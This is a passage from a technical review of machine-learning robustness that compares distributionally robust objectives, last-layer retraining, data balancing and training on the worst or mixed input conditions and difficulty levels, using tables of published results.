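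Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested in *DORO* whether such examples cause the problem. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, CVaR did worse than ordinary training, and its test accuracy jumped up and down between epochs. After they removed the 1,000 of 5,049 training examples that were hardest for an ordinary model, CVaR became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels brought the instability back but hardly hurt ordinary training.

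Their remedy sorts each batch by loss and drops the fraction $\varepsilon$ with the highest loss before applying the robust objective. In a batch of 200 with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, it drops the two highest-loss examples and trains on roughly the next 20. The table compares worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
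| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

The gain on COMPAS is tiny, and the intervals for CVaR with and without filtering overlap on CivilComments. Zhai and colleagues used group labels to pick the best settings and checkpoints, and found it very hard to pick them without those labels.

The filter can't distinguish mislabeled examples from correctly labeled ones that are hard for the model. The smallest group they tested on CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the data, so a filter that drops 1% could in principle remove the whole group. In their tests, worst-group accuracy was highest at $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and fell at larger values.

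Group DRO is less exposed, but many of the examples in its smallest groups can be mislabeled. Suppose the CelebA labels were all correct and someone flipped 1 per cent of them at random. About 670 of the 66,874 non-blond men would move into the group of blond men, which had 1,387 members, and a third of that group would then be mislabeled. A small group defined partly by its label deserves a manual check before anyone raises its weight.

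Later work proves an error bound for training on data with outliers, but only for linear models with a convex loss, so it offers no guarantee for a neural network. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that objectives such as CVaR can amplify outliers even when they include a filter. They use a different form of DRO, which guards against small changes to the data points instead of changes to their weights, and estimate the averages it needs with methods that tolerate corrupted points. If an adversary has replaced a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training data, their error bound grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so cutting the corruption from 4 to 1 per cent halves it.

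Another method limits how much any one example can count. Gourabathina and colleagues give each example the weight $e^{\gamma(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the recorded label. With $\gamma = 2$, the heaviest example has at most 7.4 times the weight of the lightest. They then train only a small correction to the classifier's outputs. Without using group labels, this method had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. It improved on ordinary training by 0.9 points on one set of hospital records and 6.1 points on another. The text models were again BERT.

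### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the features it needs. *Waterbirds* models, for example, may represent both the bird and the background but give the background too much weight in the final layer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced a correction that takes little compute. It freezes the rest of the network and trains a new final layer on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every group. With ResNet-50's 2,048 features and two classes, this means fitting only about 4,100 numbers, which leaves much less capacity for memorisation.

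*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) compares variants of this method with group DRO results reported by others. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, balanced by class | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| New last layer, balanced by class | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
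| New last layer, balanced by group | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 90.7% | 90.6% | 80.4% | 73.5% |

With balanced groups, the new layer came within four points of group DRO everywhere, and this method needs group labels only for the held-out data. More surprisingly, balancing by class (the second row) often helped a lot, although it leaves the groups unequal. The 2023 paper called this a "free lunch", since it worked even when the held-out data was a random part of the training set.

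In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of small to large groups from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and for the last-layer retraining on held-out data. Retraining gave clear gains only when the held-out data was better balanced than the original training data. They attribute the earlier gains on Waterbirds to held-out images that came from the more balanced validation set. On CelebA and CivilComments, they found that oversampling had hurt the baseline, leaving much room for improvement. Retraining the last layer can undo that harm because fitting a linear layer on fixed features is much more stable than training the whole network.

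Last-layer retraining should therefore not help if the held-out data has the same imbalance as the training data. It also can't help if the network never learned the features needed for the worst group, as with a dialect the model can't understand. On MultiNLI, where the classes are already balanced, Hill and colleagues found that ordinary training beat every version of retraining they tried without group balancing.

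The method is harder to apply to a chatbot. The last layer of a generative language model scores every token in the vocabulary, so changing it for one task affects everything else the model writes.

### Why discarding majority data can help

Throwing away training examples can reduce error on the worst group, even though in learning theory more data is normally better. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) explains this with the extremes of a sample. It studies linear classifiers that separate the training data perfectly with the widest possible margin. Such a classifier depends only on the examples nearest the boundary, and a larger sample contains more extreme examples.

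Suppose two classes lie on a line, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with centres far enough apart that the samples don't overlap. The classifier puts its threshold midway between the rightmost example of the left class and the leftmost example of the right class. With 10,000 examples in the left class, its rightmost example lies about 3.85 from the class centre on average. With 100 in the right class, its leftmost example lies about 2.51 from the class centre on average. This shifts the threshold toward the small class by half the difference, 0.67, so the classifier makes more errors on that class. If the developer keeps only 100 examples of the left class, the two distances are equal on average and the threshold returns to the middle.

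When the data has a hard limit, as in a uniform distribution, 100 examples already reach almost to the edge. The other 9,900 barely move the threshold, and discarding them makes no difference. When the groups within each class differ in size, the imbalance tilts the boundary towards the shortcut instead of shifting it, but the extreme examples play the same role.

Chaudhuri and colleagues tested the idea on real images by reducing a trained network's features to four numbers and fitting a linear classifier to them. Balancing the groups by discarding data raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. Average accuracy rose by six points on Waterbirds and fell by five on CelebA.

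The theory may describe actual training less well than you would expect from these numbers. It assumes that training reaches the widest-margin classifier, but Hill and colleagues found that a retrained last layer was still far from it after ten times the usual number of steps. It also assumes that the features are already good. If the model still has to learn them, it could have learned something from the discarded examples, which is a strong reason to keep them when the hard condition draws on skills from the easy ones.

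### Does this carry over to large language models?

Low-rank adapters such as LoRA train far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, but still enough to memorise a small group. In a 32-layer model, rank-8 adapters on four 4,096 by 4,096 matrices per layer have 8.4 million trainable parameters. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) lists overfitting on small datasets as a concern.

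Short runs look more promising. When *Delta-KNN* (2025) fine-tuned Llama with rank-8 adapters on a very small dataset for detecting Alzheimer's disease, validation loss rose after the first epoch. One epoch was also best in *asLLR* (2025), which ranks sales leads for car dealers. Higher adapter ranks generally helped in that study, though very high ones seemed to risk overfitting. Both studies measured overall performance, so they don't show what happened to the worst group.

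Training for a single epoch should help adaptive reweighting in particular, because the loss on each example is computed before the model trains on it. The group losses are then nearly as reliable as losses on held-out data, and the weights respond to real weaknesses. From the second epoch on, the losses understate the difficulty of a group the model has memorised. Oversampling a small group causes this problem sooner, because its examples repeat within the first epoch.

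The clinical-message experiments by Fodeh and colleagues come closest to a direct test, and they are the best sign so far that regularisation still matters for the worst group in a language model. The experiments used rank-16 adapters, and the model had already seen every sentence once when reweighting began. In tests of the researchers' own method, stronger regularisation lowered the validation loss of all nine groups and narrowed the range of losses from about 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29.

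Scarcity was only part of the problem in that dataset. The rarest code had 26 annotations, but the code whose loss fell most on the largest model had 839 and was the second most common. Its loss was 0.496 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.247 with their method. A group can also be hard because its label is ambiguous, and measures against memorising rare examples do little about ambiguity.

Emphasising individual hard examples also looks risky with adapters. *GRAIN* (2026) tests focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already predicts confidently. Focal loss lowered average accuracy in six of eight combinations of four models and two tasks (medical questions and school mathematics), mostly by a point or less. These tests did not measure worst-group accuracy either.

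As for stronger pretraining, LaBonte and colleagues found in 2024 experiments on image networks and BERT models that larger pretrained models generally had better worst-group accuracy, but only with suitable class balancing. All this evidence is thin. A convincing test would repeat the long and short training runs of Sagawa and colleagues on a current language model and record training and test accuracy for every group.

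### Signs in the training curves

Until then, developers have to look for overfitting in their own runs. They need to plot each group's accuracy separately, on both training and validation data, because average accuracy can keep rising while a small group's accuracy collapses. These curves are noisy when the validation groups are small. CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men, so an accuracy of 85% could be off by about five points either way, and a dip at one checkpoint is weak evidence of overfitting.

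| What the curves show | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The worst group's training loss is near zero, but its validation loss is rising | Memorisation | Stop earlier, regularise more, or set the group weights from held-out losses |
| Worst-group validation accuracy peaks and then falls while the average holds | Too many repeats of a few examples | Oversample less, discard some majority data, or collect more of the rare group |
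| Training and validation losses fall smoothly, but accuracy jumps up and down | Outliers or wrong labels | Read the highest-loss examples, correct them, and try a small filter |
| A group's weight keeps growing, but its training loss barely falls | Noisy labels or an impossible task | Check the labels and compare with a reference model |
| The worst group has low accuracy even on training data | Underfitting | Give the group more weight, train longer, or regularise less |
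| Small groups overtake large ones on validation data | Too large a size adjustment | Lower $C$ |

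## Comparisons across prompt formats, perturbed text and other input conditions

To test training on only the worst condition directly, researchers would score a model on every condition, fine-tune one copy on the worst condition and another on a mixture for the same number of steps, and then score both copies on every condition again. Most published experiments lack at least one of these parts. Often they compare the mixture with training on a standard condition, such as clean text or multiple choice, which doesn't show whether the mixture would beat training on the worst condition.

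### Noisy instructions for writing code

In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned code-writing models on about 30,000 programming tasks after adding noise to the instructions. Character noise is typos, swapped letters and changes of case. Word noise inserts or substitutes synonyms and changes word endings. Sentence noise changes the tense or translates the text into another language and back. The table shows the share of 161 Python problems that one small model, StarCoderBase-1B, solved after each kind of training.

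| Tested on | No fine-tuning | Clean text | Character noise only | Word noise only | Sentence noise only | Mixture of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 15.3% | 21.3% | 17.9% | 17.1% | 20.7% | 20.2% |
| Character noise | 2.3% | 14.3% | 15.6% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
| Word noise | 2.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 16.5% | 17.6% | 18.5% |
| Sentence noise | 3.4% | 18.9% | 16.6% | 16.8% | 20.0% | 19.2% |

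Character noise was the worst condition before fine-tuning, though only by about one problem, and the worst by four points after fine-tuning on clean text. Training on character noise alone therefore counts as training on only the hardest condition. Training on the mixture scored higher on every test set, including character noise. After training on character noise alone, word noise became the worst condition, at 15.2%, while the mixture's lowest score was 16.6%.

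The training sets appear to be the same size, so the models probably trained for the same number of steps. But the gap between 15.2% and 16.6% is only about two problems out of 161. The mixture's lead on all the test sets adds less support than it seems to, because those sets contain the same problems reworded.

The character-only model solved fewer problems with character noise than the model trained on the mixture, but it looks more robust on the study's main measure, relative degradation. This is the share of the clean score that a model loses under noise. On character noise, it was 12.9% for the character-only model and 17.8% for the mixture-trained model. The character-only model lost a smaller share only because its clean score was lower.

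Fine-tuning raised accuracy on noisy instructions far more than adding noise to the training text did. Averaged over the six models tested, accuracy on these instructions was 6.2% before fine-tuning, 26.3% after training on clean text and 26.8% after training on noisy text. Liu and colleagues recommend making 50% to 70% of the training examples noisy.

### A case where the harder condition alone did better

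Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, a study of tool-using models. The models carry out chains of 16 operations on tables, such as sorting rows or selecting columns. At each step, the model chooses which of two operations is possible at that point and writes the command for it. In the full view, the prompt shows the contents of every table made so far, while in the compact view it shows only the contents of the tables that the correct next operation needs and lists the others by name.

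The full view is harder than the compact view. Without fine-tuning on these tasks, Qwen3-8B completed 0 of 20 chains in the full view and 16 of 20 in the compact view. A newer model with 27 billion parameters completed 16 in the full view and all 20 in the compact view. The compact view has less to read, and its visible tables also show which input comes next.

In a small pilot, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on 800 single steps, either all from one view or half from each of two views. A fourth run combined the full view with one that hides tables at random and gives no hint. The table shows how many of ten new chains each model completed.

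| Training data | Full view | Compact view |
|---|---|---|
| Full view only | 8 | 6 |
| Compact view only | 0 | 10 |
| Half full, half compact | 1 | 10 |
| Half full, half with tables hidden at random | 6 | 7 |

The model trained on the harder view alone completed 8 chains in the full view and 6 in the compact view, while the model trained on the full/compact mixture completed 1 and 10. Completing at least six in both views favors hardest-only training, but the result comes from one training run per row and ten tasks. The full-view difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of tasks. An exact test gives p = 0.016 or 0.039, depending on whether the hardest-only model also completed the one chain that the mixture model did. The compact-view difference is inconclusive (p = 0.125).

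A different random seed could change the results more than different tasks would. In a larger experiment with three seeds and 50 chains, models trained only on the full view completed 35 to 49 chains in that view and 24 to 50 in the compact view. That experiment did not include a mixture.

The pilot matched the number of examples and steps, so the mixture contained half as many full-view examples. This probably explains part of its failure. In an earlier run on the full view alone, the model chose the right step 85.6% of the time after 320 examples and 91.3% after 480. The mixture reached 81.9% after 400 full-view examples, which is only somewhat behind. Because errors accumulate over 16 steps, a moderate loss of accuracy per step can make most chains fail.

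But the mixture with randomly hidden tables also had 400 full-view examples, and it reached 97.5%. So the compact examples prepared the model less well for the full view than the randomly masked ones did. The model may have learned from them to pick whichever operation used a visible table, which doesn't help when every table is visible. Nie and colleagues' controls do not settle this, but extending the mixture run to 800 full-view examples would distinguish between the two explanations.

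Transfer from the easier view to the harder one failed much more consistently. With all three seeds, models trained only on the compact view completed 50 of 50 chains in that view and none in the full view. A single pair of Qwen3-8B models showed the same asymmetry. The model trained on the full view completed all 50 chains in both views, so no mixture could have done better in its worst view on those tasks.

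Nie and colleagues also found cases with the opposite result. In one, the correct operation depended on whether a table contained a negative number. Within this budget, models trained only on the full view, the harder condition, chose correctly 49 to 52 times out of 100, no better than guessing. Models trained on the compact view were right 100 times out of 100 in that view and 59 times in the full view, slightly more than the models trained on the full view. The researchers did not try a mixture on this task.

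Another comparison used ScienceWorld, a simulator of simple science tasks such as boiling and melting. Before training, the two views were equally hard for a 27-billion-parameter model. After training on the full view, it completed 7 of 30 attempts in that view and none in the compact one. After training on the compact view, it completed 8 in the full view and 6 in the compact one. The rules for constructing these views differed from those in the other experiment, so the two results do not contradict each other. Still, a developer can't assume that training on the view with more information will always transfer.

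Results for task length were also mixed. On the table chains, a 1.7B model trained on four-step chains completed 20 of 20 at that length, 5 of 20 with eight steps and none with 16 steps. In ScienceWorld, training only on short tasks led to 46 completions in 90 attempts, compared with 27 for training on a mixture of lengths, although training on the mixture gave better predictions of individual steps. On the longest tasks, each approach completed 5 of 30. The long and short ScienceWorld tasks also differ in subject, and no run trained on long tasks alone.

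### Training on one prompt template or many

In the largest experiment on prompt templates, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026, *Prompt-Robust Language Models*) fine-tuned four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others whose tasks were not in the training data. The baseline used one template per dataset. The other runs used every available template, with three ways of grouping examples into the batches that the model processes before each update. The experiment did not test the worst template.

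The table gives the Rouge-L score under each test dataset's worst template, averaged over the datasets. Rouge-L compares the wording of the model's answer with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 0.308 | 0.416 | 0.210 | 0.519 |
| One template, five passes | 0.354 | not run | 0.242 | not run |
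| All templates, shuffled | 0.406 | 0.485 | 0.310 | 0.458 |
| All templates of an example in one batch | 0.452 | 0.467 | 0.379 | 0.464 |
| One template per batch | 0.449 | 0.462 | 0.363 | 0.493 |

Training with one template per batch still uses a mixture, because the model trains on every template during the run. This method raised the worst-template score of Llama3.2-1B from 0.210 to 0.363. Some of that gain came from extra training, since the baseline had only about a fifth as many updates. Giving the baseline five passes through its data closed about a fifth of the gap for Llama3.2-1B and a third for Qwen3-0.6B. The larger models had no such control.

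For Llama3.1-8B, the same method lowered the score from 0.519 to 0.493, and the other two mixtures scored even lower. Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest that this model was already strong enough to leave little room for improvement. The timing of the last checkpoint may also have mattered, because this run's validation score varied by up to ten points on a 100-point scale between checkpoints.

The study gives no rule for choosing the single template, so the baseline doesn't count as hardest-only training. Templates are also specific to datasets, so the model could not have trained on the worst template in the test. The experiment tests whether variety in training helps with unfamiliar templates.

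Even that effect depends on how answers are scored. Sadrieh and Štefánik also checked which of the listed answers the model assigned the highest probability, without asking it to write one. By this measure, using one template per batch changed worst-template accuracy from 40.3% to 41.8% for Llama3.2-1B and from 42.9% to 42.8% for Qwen3-0.6B. Much of the large gain in Rouge-L may therefore come from writing answers in the expected form, which is useful in practice, rather than from understanding more of the prompts.

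More elaborate methods rarely beat plain mixing. PPCL penalizes the model for giving different output probabilities for two wordings of a question, and CoIN trains it to represent equivalent prompts similarly. PPCL made the two Llama models' output probabilities more consistent across templates than any other method did, but only on the tasks used in training. CoIN's effect carried over to new tasks when the input included the correct answer along with the prompt, but most of its advantage disappeared when the input was only the prompt, as it is when the model starts to answer. CoIN did beat plain mixing on Llama3.1-8B, where it had the highest worst-template score, at 0.530.

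### Do templates pull the model in opposite directions?

Sadrieh and Štefánik attribute the differences between batches to conflicting gradients. A template's gradient shows, for each weight, whether raising that weight would increase or decrease the loss on that template. If two templates' gradients have opposite signs for a weight, changing it lowers the loss on one template and raises it on the other. At least two templates had gradients with opposite signs for 57% of the trained weights in one Llama model and 64% in the other. These conflicts were strongest in the early layers, which depend most on the wording of the prompt.

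A model with two weights might have a gradient of $(3, 1)$ on one template and $(2, -1)$ on another. The average is $(2.5, 0)$, so the second weight doesn't change, but moving the first weight still lowers both losses. The gradients point in mostly the same direction even though they conflict on half the weights.

The gradients measured on different templates look similar. Their cosine similarity averaged about 0.54, on a scale where 1 means identical directions, 0 unrelated ones and −1 opposite ones. Even the least similar pair averaged 0.29. A positive value means a small enough gradient step on one template also lowers the loss on the other. Averaging the gradients cancelled only 18% to 20% of their size.

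The 57% to 64% figure sounds more alarming partly because it includes every weight on which any two templates disagree, so it grows with the number of templates. If the templates' gradients were normally distributed with a pairwise correlation of 0.5, about 60% of the weights would show at least one disagreement with four templates, and 67% with five.

The scores also fit poorly with the explanation that mixing templates within a batch causes the harm. If it did, separate batches should have given higher worst-template scores. Fully mixed batches had slightly higher worst-template scores on three of the four models, although their best-template scores were lower on those models. Separate batches also do not remove the conflict, because one update partly undoes another, and with small steps the total change is about the same as with mixed batches.

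### Choosing which questions to rewrite

The cross-format study by Liu and colleagues (a different team from the code study's) compared training on multiple choice alone with training on four answer formats. The worst format before training was fill-in-the-blank, not multiple choice, so this study did not test training on only the hardest format either.

In two of the runs, 30% of the training questions appeared in all four formats and the others appeared as multiple choice. Those 30% were chosen at random in one run, and in the other they were the questions on which the untrained model's accuracy varied most between formats. A third run used the same number of training examples, all multiple choice.

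| Training of GLM4-9B | Multiple choice | Fill-in-the-blank | Solved in all four formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 24.8% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 22.6% | 12.1% |
| Random 30% rewritten | 51.6% | 28.0% | 17.0% |
| Most format-sensitive 30% rewritten | 51.1% | 28.4% | 17.8% |
| All questions rewritten | 52.7% | 32.5% | 19.6% |

Training on multiple choice improved performance on multiple choice but slightly reduced it on the worst format. Both partial mixtures helped with the same number of training examples, so the gain came from the extra formats rather than extra training. Rewriting everything helped most, but it used about twice as many examples as the partial mixtures.

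At a 30% budget, targeting the sensitive questions beat random selection by 0.8 points. With Llama-3.1-8B, random selection did better at that budget, scoring 13.0% against 11.9% for targeted selection. At smaller budgets, targeted selection was slightly ahead on both models. The study gives only one score per setting, so these differences may well be noise.

The selection rule also differs from training on the highest losses, because it ranks questions by how much the model's results vary between formats. The top places go to questions that the model always solves in two formats and never solves in the other two. A question that it fails in all four formats is among the hardest, but it has no variation and goes to the bottom of the list. The rule seems a sensible way to find knowledge that the model has but cannot use in every format.

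### When the target condition is missing from the data

Some developers have no training data for the condition they care about, as is common with dialects. Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, continued the pretraining of Llama-2-7B on standard German, Italian and Arabic text, either clean or with one of four kinds of artificial noise. They trained each version for 2,500 steps with three seeds. They then froze the model, trained a small classifier on the standard language and tested it on dialects.

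Training on text with random character noise gave the best dialect results in six of nine combinations of language and task. On German intent detection (recognising what a user wants), accuracy was 61.1% without further training, 65.4% after training on clean text and 71.2% after training with character noise. Clean text was best for recognising names in Arabic. In eight of the nine combinations, random noise beat noise designed to imitate the sound changes of real dialects.

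No version was trained on the worst dialect or on a combination of several kinds of noise. Each noisy version left half the documents unchanged, so even the "single" conditions mixed clean and noisy text. The results support adding variation when the target data are missing, but they do not show whether the clean text could have been left out.

Training on too narrow a range can also make a model worse than it was before. Gündüz (2026), in *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution*, fine-tuned Whisper, an open speech recogniser, on 997 hours of Turkish, more than half of it from a podcast collection. The fine-tuned model's word error rate on a public test of media recordings was 9.0%, about three points lower than the original's. On a private set of noisy recordings, it was 12.8%, against 11.9% for the original. On another team's benchmark of 20 acoustic conditions, the original beat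 the fine-tuned model in every group of conditions.

The training data followed the recordings on a public leaderboard and was not chosen as the worst condition, but training only on the hardest condition carries the same danger. Gündüz's own check, which used recordings from the same sources as the training data, did not reveal this danger and ranked a later fine-tuned model above the original. A developer who tests only on the conditions in the training pool can miss the danger in the same way.

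A later model used a broader mixture, a larger starting model and checkpoint averaging, and performed about as well as its unmodified starting model on an outside test, with error rates of 8.16% and 8.26%. Because all three changed at once, the result may not be due to the broader mixture. The model's architecture also matters. In a controlled Kazakh experiment with three seeds, fine-tuning raised the error on unfamiliar recordings by 2.2 points for one architecture and lowered it by 3.5 points for another.

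### Why transfer can run in one direction

Data from condition A can help on condition B even when B's data don't help on A, as Siboni and Rostami (2026) show in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*. They studied task types instead of input conditions, generating eight kinds of exercise from one collection of neuroscience papers. In each run, they trained a model on 6,000 examples divided equally among some of the types, then tested it on a type left out of that run.

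They then fitted a simple equation to the results:

$$y_T(M) = \mu_T + \sum_{S \in M} \beta_{S \to T}$$

Here $y_T(M)$ is the accuracy on the left-out type $T$ after training on the mixture $M$, $\mu_T$ is a constant, and $\beta_{S \to T}$ is the gain or loss from including type $S$. Because the total number of examples is fixed, adding one type leaves fewer examples of the others.

For Qwen3-32B, replacing an average exercise type with definitions raised accuracy by 5.3 points on questions that combine several facts. Adding these questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. One plausible reason is that a multi-fact question requires knowing what the terms mean, while writing a definition does not require combining facts. The two types' effects on each other differed reliably in 14 of the 28 pairs, and in three of these pairs the effects had clearly opposite signs.

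Gradients measured at the start of training cannot reveal this asymmetry. With ordinary gradient descent, a small step on B changes the loss on A by about

$$-\eta \, \nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Swapping A and B leaves the product unchanged, so the first small step transfers equally well in both directions. The difference appears only as training continues.

Training on condition A can help on condition B even when training on B hurts on A, as a model with one adjustable number $t$ shows. Let the losses be $(t-1)^2$ on A and $(t-3)^2$ on B, and start at $t = 0$, where they are 1 and 9. Training on A until its loss stops falling moves $t$ to 1, which lowers the loss on B from 9 to 4. Training on B until its loss stops falling moves $t$ to 3, which raises the loss on A from 1 to 4. Both losses fall as $t$ rises from 0 to 1, but training on B then moves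 $t$ past the best value for A. A very short run on B would stop before that and give the impression that training on B helps on A.

One harmful type can also cancel the benefit of the rest. Training Qwen3-32B on all seven other types only raised accuracy on the multi-fact questions from 20% to 22%. Dropping three types, including exercises in criticising research methods, raised it to 34% with the same number of examples. An equal mixture is therefore a weak baseline for hardest-only training if one condition interferes with the others. But mixtures chosen for one target scored an average of 2.4 points lower on the remaining tasks than the equal mixture.

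### A pilot with every condition

The earlier pilot compared one suspected worst condition with all the others together. If there are only a few conditions, a separate run for each one also shows which of the others are worth keeping:

1. Score the starting model on every condition, using the same questions in each if possible.
2. Make one copy of the model per condition and fine-tune each on that condition alone, with equal numbers of examples and steps.
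3. Score every copy on every condition, halfway through the run and at the end.
4. Use the results to pick two or three mixtures, and train those for the full planned length alongside the equal mixture and the worst condition alone.

Suppose an assistant has to answer questions in clean text, in text full of typos and in automatic transcripts of speech. The pilot gives these accuracies:

| Trained on | Clean text | Typos | Transcripts |
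|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88% | 72% | 60% |
| Clean text | 90% | 72% | 60% |
| Typos | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| Transcripts | 80% | 68% | 74% |

The model initially scores lowest on transcripts. Training on them raises that score by 14 points, so the condition is learnable, but it lowers the other two scores, leaving typos the lowest at 68 per cent. Training on typos improves all three scores, so transfer between typos and transcripts goes only one way. The model learns almost nothing new from clean text, which would mainly be useful for preventing the eight-point loss in the first column.

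The average of the changes in each column, weighted by the share of each kind of data, gives a rough forecast for a mixture. A mixture of three quarters transcripts and one quarter typos would change the score on transcripts by $0.75 \times 14 + 0.25 \times 6 = 12$ points.

| Mixture | Clean text | Typos | Transcripts | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts only | 80% | 68% | 74% | 68% |
| Equal shares of all three | 86.7% | 74% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
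| 75% transcripts, 25% typos | 82.5% | 71.5% | 72% | 71.5% |

Training only on the worst condition narrowly beats the equal mixture in this forecast, and adding typos beats both. If 82.5 per cent on clean text is too low, the developer can add some clean examples and accept a slightly lower worst-case score.

The forecast assumes that effects add up. In Siboni and Rostami's tests, adding up the effects of the types explained 77% of the variation in Qwen3-32B's accuracy on unseen mixtures, and allowing for interactions between pairs raised this to 84%. But they estimated the effects from mixtures, and a condition may act differently alone. With three conditions there are only seven possible combinations in equal shares, so a developer able to do short runs could test them all.

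Small differences in the table are unreliable. If two models are tested on the same 1,000 questions and differ on 15 per cent of them, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points. So the four-point loss on typos is probably real, but the two-point gain on clean text may not be. The decisive runs are worth repeating with another seed, because Nie and colleagues' results varied so much between seeds.

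Comparing the halfway and final scores helps detect the delayed harm in the example with $t$. If training on transcripts raises the typo score to 74 per cent by the halfway point and then lowers it to 68 per cent, a longer run will probably lower it further.

A smaller model may be good enough for the pilot. Siboni and Rostami found similar patterns of transfer in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the mixtures they chose using the largest model beat equal shares in 11 of 12 tests on smaller ones. Their 24-run pilot took about 22 GPU-hours on the 32-billion-parameter model. The patterns did not carry over well to a second collection of texts, so new data need a new pilot. The starting scores should still come from the model the developer plans to release, because its worst condition may differ from the smaller model's.

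## Comparisons across levels of problem difficulty

Difficulty usually depends on the problem itself, whereas prompt formats and noise change how a problem looks. Easy and hard groups therefore contain different questions, which may need different skills. If the hard problems require all the skills the easy ones do, fine-tuning on the hardest alone could improve performance on both. It did in one of the most direct supervised tests, but mixing in easier problems worked better. In a study of translation, training on hard examples alone had a small advantage. In other studies, training at one difficulty level helped little at levels far from it.

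### Searching for the hardest version of a problem

*LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) varies the details of a problem while keeping its solution steps the same. It uses symbolic templates, which are problems with slots for names, objects and numbers, such as a problem about how long a cook needs to peel and sauté a certain amount of food. The versions of a template therefore resemble conditions.

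Their method, logic-preserving difficulty scaling, rates a version as difficult if the model's answer to it is unlike the model's correct answers to other versions. The researchers take the activations (the numbers a network computes internally) from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and average them over the answer, which gives a vector $h$. They do the same for about 200 correct answers to the same template, and compute the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of those vectors. The difficulty score is

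$$D = (h-\mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h-\mu)$$

This is a form of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the mean relative to the usual spread in that direction. For a single number instead of a vector, an answer 4 units from the mean scores 4 if the standard deviation is 2, and 16 if it is 1. On school maths templates from GSM-Symbolic, a wrong answer by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a higher score than a right one 80% of the time. A wrong answer had higher perplexity than a right one 44% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

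A template can have too many versions to test them all, so the researchers use a beam search, which keeps a short list of the hardest versions found so far:

1. Change one slot at a time in each version on the list, and add some random versions.
2. Give every candidate a cheap score that depends only on the question, so the model doesn't have to answer it.
3. For each version on the list, select 16 candidates, about 60% of them by the cheap score and the rest at random.
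4. Let the model answer the selected candidates and compute $D$ for each answer.
5. Keep the 16 versions with the highest $D$, and repeat for 15 rounds.

After six rounds, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's median accuracy on the listed versions was zero. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on all the versions explored was 17.6% below its accuracy on the original problems, while its accuracy on randomly chosen versions was 9.7% below.

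### Training on easy and hard failures

Mondorf and colleagues trained only on versions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had answered wrongly. They ranked these failures by $D$ and divided them into three sets of 2,898, so even the "easiest" set contains only versions the model had failed. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set and on each of several mixtures, using worked solutions, and tested every copy on 990 other versions and on three groups of 133 failures.

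| Training data | All test versions | Easiest failures | Middle failures | Hardest failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.29% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Easiest third | 72.93% | 78.20% | 60.15% | 36.84% |
| Middle third | 81.11% | 75.94% | 85.71% | 53.38% |
| Hardest third | 83.03% | 73.68% | 85.71% | 85.71% |
| 30% middle, 70% hardest | 84.75% | 74.44% | 86.47% | 83.46% |
| 20% easiest, 30% middle, 50% hardest | 88.18% | 86.47% | 91.73% | 83.46% |
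| 10% easiest, 10% middle, 80% hardest | 86.87% | 80.45% | 88.72% | 85.71% |
| Random failures | 86.16% | 80.45% | 87.97% | 72.93% |

Training on the hardest third worked best of the three single-level runs. On the easiest failures, it came within six questions of training on those failures. Training on the easiest third helped much less on the hardest failures.

Every mixture in the table did even better than hardest-only training on the full test. A random sample of failures is close to a uniform mixture, with about a third from each level, and training on it beat hardest-only training by 3.1 points. The 20/30/50 mixture did best, beating hardest-only training by 5.2 points. The model trained on it solved 17 more of the easiest failures and only three fewer of the hardest.

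The ranking changes somewhat on the worst of the three failure groups alone. Hardest-only training (73.68%) and random sampling (72.93%) differ there by one question, and the 20/30/50 mixture is about ten points ahead of both.

The researchers repeated the experiment on FinChain, a set of financial templates, with 900 test versions and 162 failures at each level.

| Training data | All test versions | Easiest failures | Middle failures | Hardest failures |
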